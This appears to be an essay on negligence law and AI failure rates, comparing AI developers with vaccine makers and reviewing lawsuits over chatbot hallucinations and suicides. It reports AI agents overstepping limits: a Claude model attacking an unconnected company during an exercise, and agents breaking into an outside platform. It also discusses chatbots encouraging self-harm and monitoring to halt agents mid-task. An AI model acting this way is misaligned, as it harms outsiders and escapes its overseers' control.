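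Some people cannot act on a warning. Anita's mother mainly spoke Spanish and had a seventh-grade education. She signed a form releasing the State of Texas from liability but probably did not understand it. The nurse had read Wyeth's printed warning, but the clinic did not pass such warnings on.

Normally a drug maker needs to warn only the prescribing doctor, who weighs the risks for each patient. The courts refused to apply that rule to the mass clinics because no doctor was assessing patients individually, and Wyeth had ample reason to know it. A developer's system card is similar to Wyeth's leaflet. It may be an adequate warning to a hospital whose staff read it and adapt their procedures, but it is a poor warning to the public if the developer knows that most users will never open it.

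Other victims never get a chance to read a warning. Chief Judge Howard describes a wrongful-death claim over Daniel Sheehan, who caught polio from his daughter after she had taken the oral vaccine. A warning to the family might have reached him, but the company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked had no connection with the exercise, so no notice to the model's users would have reached anyone there.

### Two AI failures with different profiles

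Hallucinations are common and usually minor, while severe unauthorised actions by AI agents are very rare but could do serious harm. British guidance to doctors, which the Supreme Court cited in the Montgomery case, covers both kinds of risk. Doctors must tell patients about a serious outcome even if it is very unlikely, and should also mention less serious complications if they are frequent.

A rare failure may cause a greater expected loss than a common one. Suppose one chatbot reply in 20 contains a serious error, and each error causes an average loss of 10 cents because most people notice it or are not affected. The expected loss is half a cent per reply. If an agent does $1 million of damage once in 10 million tasks, the expected loss is 10 cents per task, or 20 times as much.

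The table lists measures that reasonable care could require for each failure. Which of these measures a particular developer would have to take would depend on their cost and how well they work.

| Measure | Hallucination | Severe unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A notice beside unverified citations, drug doses and similar claims | A notice to the business running the agent, describing the situations that have led to harm |
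| Monitoring | Regular checks on a sample of answers in each field | Continuous monitoring that can stop the agent during a task |
| Targeted restriction | Looking up citations and doses instead of recalling them | Narrow permissions, and no live internet access unless the task needs it |
| Further testing | Tests for each profession that uses the model | Long tasks, impossible tasks and tasks with faulty settings |
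| Withdrawal | Ending a particular use if people cannot check the answers | Ending a use, or withdrawing the version, if nothing else controls the danger |

A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is easy to add but does little to protect users from hallucinations. It applies equally to every reply, so it doesn't help the user decide which one to check. The spray deodorant's label listed aluminium sulphate, which was just as uninformative to someone who did not know she was allergic to it. A notice beside a particular citation saying that the model has not looked it up is much more useful, because a lawyer can check that citation immediately.

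Hallucination would rarely justify withdrawing a whole model, because most users gain more from the model than they lose. Withdrawing it from one use is easier to justify. Offering a tool that gives drug doses to patients at home, with no pharmacist to check the doses, may be unreasonable even if the same model is useful in a hospital pharmacy.

Developers have to rely more on restrictions when the model is an agent, because the people in danger are often outsiders. A note from the operator prohibiting access worked in Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, but reminders became less effective over time in another experiment, so a developer should not rely on a note alone. Monitoring is promising because the incidents lasted at least 10 hours, long enough for somebody to intervene. A small risk does not excuse omitting a precaution as easy as disconnecting an exercise from the internet,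 just as it did not excuse the shipowners in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, who had no good reason to let oil escape.

Testing matters for both failures, because a company cannot avoid the duty to warn by failing to look for dangers. In *Feldman v Lederle*, New Jersey's highest court held that drug makers must warn of dangers they should have known about from reasonably obtainable information. Horvath, writing about medical devices, points out that such information is costly to produce, and that lawsuits can give manufacturers a reason to produce and disclose it. An AI developer already has much of the necessary data in its logs.

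### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Every batch of Wyeth's Type III vaccine came from the same seed virus, which the company had obtained from Sabin and preserved, so it was reasonable to use the 1962 figures to judge a dose from 1963. But AI developers keep changing their products. In ChatGPT, for example, GPT-5.4 misstated the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2 did.

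After an update, the developer still knows that the failure can happen but no longer has a reliable estimate of how often. It cannot call the failure unforeseeable in the new version or defend that version with the old one's low rate. Similarly, if the old version had a high rate, that proves little for a claimant about the likelihood of harm from the new one, because the update may have fixed the fault.

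The figures also measure different things. The Surgeon General counted cases of polio, so his rate was already a probability of injury, while developers mostly count failures, which may not injure anyone. A failure rate of one in a million may therefore represent a far smaller danger than the vaccine did.

Comment k also fits AI models badly. It protects products that nobody can make safe with present knowledge, such as the early rabies vaccine, which often did serious harm but prevented certain death. Some hallucination may be unavoidable in a useful model, but a developer can often reduce a particular failure by retraining the model, adding a filter or removing a permission. The developer would have to show that it had tried these fixes before calling the remaining risk unavoidable.

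A vaccine leaflet can stay accurate for years, but a model update may make the failure rate in a notice wrong within weeks. The notice should give the model version and the date of measurement, and the developer should measure the rate again before using the same notice for a new version.

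## How lawsuits about AI have treated error rates

In May 2025 a trial judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which considered whether the company had been negligent when ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement. The claimant showed that the model had made a false statement but offered no evidence of how much care OpenAI should have taken.

### The radio host and the invented accusation

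In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to ABA Journal, ChatGPT falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation.

Riehl had several warnings that ChatGPT might be wrong. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that ChatGPT at first told him it could not access the internet, and that OpenAI's terms of use said ChatGPT's answers were sometimes inaccurate. According to AEI, ChatGPT also told him that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, well before the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes, Riehl knew the accusation was invented.

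Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not proved fault, and he could not show any recoverable damages. He had admitted that he suffered no actual loss.

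The ruling on fault is the most relevant here. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge's finding that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. Walters did not try to rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company had gone to "great lengths" to reduce hallucination and that its efforts were industry-leading.

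Neither description is an error rate. A company could lead its industry whether its model got 5% or 50% of answers wrong. A more useful figure would have been how often ChatGPT invented a summary when a user asked about a document it could not open. That rate might have been high, and the obvious precaution was for the model to keep declining to summarize the document, as it had at first.

Walters had some opportunity to look for such evidence. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* says that OpenAI sought summary judgment after discovery, the stage when each side can demand the other's documents.

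### Releasing a model that will make mistakes

Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, since it knew ChatGPT would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because no developer could then operate a language model without paying for every error, however careful it had been. That is a good answer to the argument Walters made. Knowing that errors will happen makes them foreseeable, but that alone doesn't make a release negligent, just as a newspaper isn't negligent to publish because it knows it will print some mistakes.

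Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that releasing a model can be negligent if the remaining risk is unreasonably large. The paper cites, among other cases, *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

The two positions are compatible if the claimant can show an error rate. "The model sometimes makes things up" is true of every language model on sale, so it can't distinguish a careful release from a careless one. But if a claimant could show, for example, that the model invented a summary 60% of the time when it could not open a document, and that $1 million of extra training would have halved that rate, the court could weigh the cost of the training against the errors it would have prevented.

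*Walters* leaves most of the law unsettled. It is a trial court's decision, so other courts need not follow it, and Goldman thinks little can be learned from such a weak case. The warnings mattered so much because Riehl already distrusted the answer, so they would probably matter much less if a patient believed a false drug dose and took it.

The court also judged OpenAI by the standard of its own industry. Goldman points out that OpenAI is dominant enough to more or less set that standard itself. In an ordinary negligence case, following industry practice would be a weaker defence because, as Choi explains, it is not enough if the whole industry takes too little care.

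### Chatbots and suicide

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her son's dependence on a role-playing chatbot led to his suicide. A federal court in Florida allowed her negligence claim to proceed in 2025. According to Fathom, an AI policy organisation, the court did so because she alleged that the developers knew the product's risks and released it anyway.

That sounds much like the argument that failed in *Walters*. Garcia alleged a death, a far more serious harm, but the two rulings also came at different stages. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a claim at the outset, the judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true. Walters also survived that stage, and lost only when he had to produce evidence. A claimant can therefore begin a case without a failure rate, but may need one, or other proof of carelessness, to win.

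The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Two of the seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* are for negligence, one over ChatGPT's design and the other over a failure to warn. As Ramakrishnan summarises the allegations, OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and compressed months of safety evaluation into one week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. If this is true, it is evidence of poor care, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4o failed.

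The figures in the case mostly concern Adam's own conversations. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, reports in its *Litigation Case Study* that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more than Adam did, and that self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

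All of these figures could be correct, and they may overlap, since a reply that gave Adam a suicide helpline number could count both as a mention of suicide and as a direction to seek help. A jury would learn more from the share of his messages about suicide that received a dangerous reply. 100 good replies would cover most of those messages if he sent 120, but if he sent 1,000, as many as 900 could have received bad replies.

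The flags may be the most important of these figures. Fortune (2025) reports the family's allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. If that is right, OpenAI can't defend itself by citing the average risk to its users. The court would need to know how often an account with that pattern of flags belongs to someone in real danger, and how great a burden it would have been to intervene in all such accounts, including the false alarms.

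In its formal answer, OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed thorough testing before release, including tests related to users' mental health. A pass proves little unless the jury knows what the tests covered and what score counted as a pass. For example, a model could do well on tests of single messages and still fail in a conversation that lasts for months.

OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and says he told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents a different family, says that 15-year-old Mathias Habib had no mental health problems before the conversations that preceded his suicide. Causation may therefore be easier to prove in his case, but foreseeability may be harder if his messages gave OpenAI less warning.

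### Where the cases stand

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped twelve California lawsuits, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported the grouping, which the Raines opposed. The judge paused all twelve suits until the court system assigned a trial judge. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law filed three more suits that it expected to join the group, including one for Habib's family.

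In April 2026 a federal judge let a separate suit by the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself continue. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) reports that the judge had "substantial doubt" that a related state case would resolve the federal one. This ruling and the February order both concern how the courts should handle the cases, so neither judge had to decide how often ChatGPT fails or whether OpenAI had been careless.

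OpenAI is also asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its own model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. OpenAI's argument in Florida is different because it concerns what a user would do. A rate of harmful replies would not rebut that argument, but evidence of how often conversations like the gunman's precede violence might.

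### Claims that depend on other numbers

Some newer lawsuits don't require the court to weigh a probability of injury. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, but they also dispute its claim that ChatGPT is generally "trustworthy and reliable". An overall error rate on ordinary questions is more useful in these suits than in a negligence case because it bears directly on whether the reliability claim was true.

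*Winters v. OpenAI*, a suit over health advice, relies partly on *negligence per se*, the theory that breaking a safety law is itself proof of carelessness. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* says the case will test whether this theory, combined with new state laws on licensing and AI disclosure, can apply to a chatbot's design. If it can, the claimant may not need to show that the failure was likely, because the legislature has already decided that the conduct is unacceptable.

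In November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a California court for an injunction against five AI developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". This estimate is a forecast, not a rate measured from past trials. Anthropic would find it hard to call catastrophe far-fetched given that estimate, but the estimate can't show how likely a particular injury is.

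The figures offered in these cases have different gaps:

| Figure | Who offers it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more than Adam Raine | His family's side | How many of the mentions were attempts to help |
| Self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold | His family's side | How many messages he sent, and how accurate the flags were |
| ChatGPT directed him to seek help over 100 times | OpenAI | How many of his messages called for such a reply |
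| ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users | Claimants seeking coordination | How many of them received a dangerous reply |
| A 25% chance that AI goes very badly | Advocacy groups, quoting Amodei | Any observed occasions behind the estimate |

### Who holds the numbers

Error rates in deployment come from private logs, so a claimant has to rely on what the developer publishes or what a court makes it disclose. National Law Review predicts that discovery will be the main dispute in the California cases, with claimants seeking internal safety evaluations and records of attempts to make the models misbehave.

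Those records may contain test rates but no deployment rate for the failure at issue. A claimant's expert could then ask for a random sample of conversations to grade, although the court would have to protect users' privacy. Without such a sample, a forecast from public conversations, like Sheahan and Carroll's, may be precise enough if the case is not close to the break-even point.

Courts know how to use error rates. Ramakrishnan notes that courts consider a car model's overall fatality rate in design cases, and that they don't need to understand how an AI model works internally any more than they need to understand a driver's brain.

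Finding an expert witness to explain the figures may be harder. According to Ramakrishnan, many outside experts used to work for the leading developers and probably still own shares in them. Independent testing groups also depend on those developers for access to models. Walters did not rebut OpenAI's expert, and even a claimant with a much stronger case might struggle to find someone willing to testify.

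Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a *malfunction doctrine*. If a claimant proves that a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. The proposal adapts an existing rule for accidents that ordinarily happen because somebody was negligent.

Whether a jury can soundly infer carelessness from a failure depends partly on failure rates. Suppose ten developers have equally popular models. Nine are careful, and their models each cause one serious failure a year, while the tenth is careless and its model causes ten. The careless developer is then responsible for 10 of the 19 failures, or 53%, so a jury that knew only that a failure had occurred could conclude that carelessness was slightly more likely than not. If carelessness only tripled the failure rate, the careless developer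 would be responsible for 3 of the 12 failures, and inferring carelessness would usually be wrong.

The doctrine would still help because a developer that stayed silent would risk losing, which gives it a reason to produce its own figures. A developer with a low error rate and good precautions could show both to the jury.

### The incentive not to measure

A developer that measures a failure creates evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan argues that a record of testing can help a claimant prove both that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products are also tempted to avoid testing, but regulators often require them to test. AI developers have faced far fewer such requirements.

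Suppose a developer expects 20 claims of $10 million each over a failure whose rate it has never measured. Suppose also that claimants would win 20% of these cases without a measured rate and 50% with one. Measuring the rate would then raise expected damages from $40 million to $100 million. The developer would save money by not measuring it, unless the results helped prevent more than 60% of the injuries.

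Strict liability would not solve this. Punitive damages would still depend on what the company knew, and the company would have even more to lose by creating evidence that its product caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing whether to publish a model's weights, which lets anyone run it privately. If the developer published them, it would have no logs of that private use, so victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove which model the attacker had used. Without those logs, nobody could measure how often the model fails across all its uses.

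The argument is convincing about incentives, but it doesn't fully predict what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic have published many unflattering failure rates. Careful records can also help a defendant, as they probably did in *Walters*. However, OpenAI won that case with evidence of its precautions, so a cautious company lawyer might conclude that it is safest to document every precaution and leave the remaining failure rate unmeasured.

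The law can treat a failure to test as carelessness. Courts already expect drug makers to know what reasonable research would have revealed. Choi says that an AI developer could not excuse itself by saying it did not know about a commonly used technique, but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research. Simulating deployment before release may still count as cutting-edge. Two leading developers already grade samples of real conversations, so that practice is harder to call cutting-edge, at least for a company of similar size.

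A plaintiff can also ask for an *adverse inference*, which lets a jury assume that missing evidence would have hurt the side that failed to keep it. This works better for deleted logs than for studies that nobody ran. Even for deleted logs, American federal courts generally require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A developer that routinely deletes conversations to protect users' privacy may have a good argument that it had no such intent.

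Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures go further and impose extra damages on a developer that loses a case after failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example above, tripling the damages would raise the expected cost of not measuring to $120 million. The developer would then expect to lose less money by measuring the failure, even if it could not fix it. Ramakrishnan doubts that penalties alone would be enough and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts checking their work.

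### What incident reports can supply

Two state laws will expose some AI failures without a lawsuit. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and will have 72 hours in New York.

These laws focus on extreme dangers. Ramakrishnan notes that both cover a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, and that California's definition also mentions cyberattacks. Reports under these laws could therefore be useful evidence about severe unauthorised actions, but they are unlikely to show how often models invent citations or flatter users.

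An incident report also gives only the numerator of a failure rate. To calculate the rate, a regulator would need to know how many comparable tasks the developer's models had carried out in the same period and how the developer had searched for failures.

A company can't report an incident it has not noticed. Irreplaceable Education Fund alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into an outside platform in July 2026. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly may also file more reports than a careless rival, so a court that compared only the number of reports could blame the wrong company.
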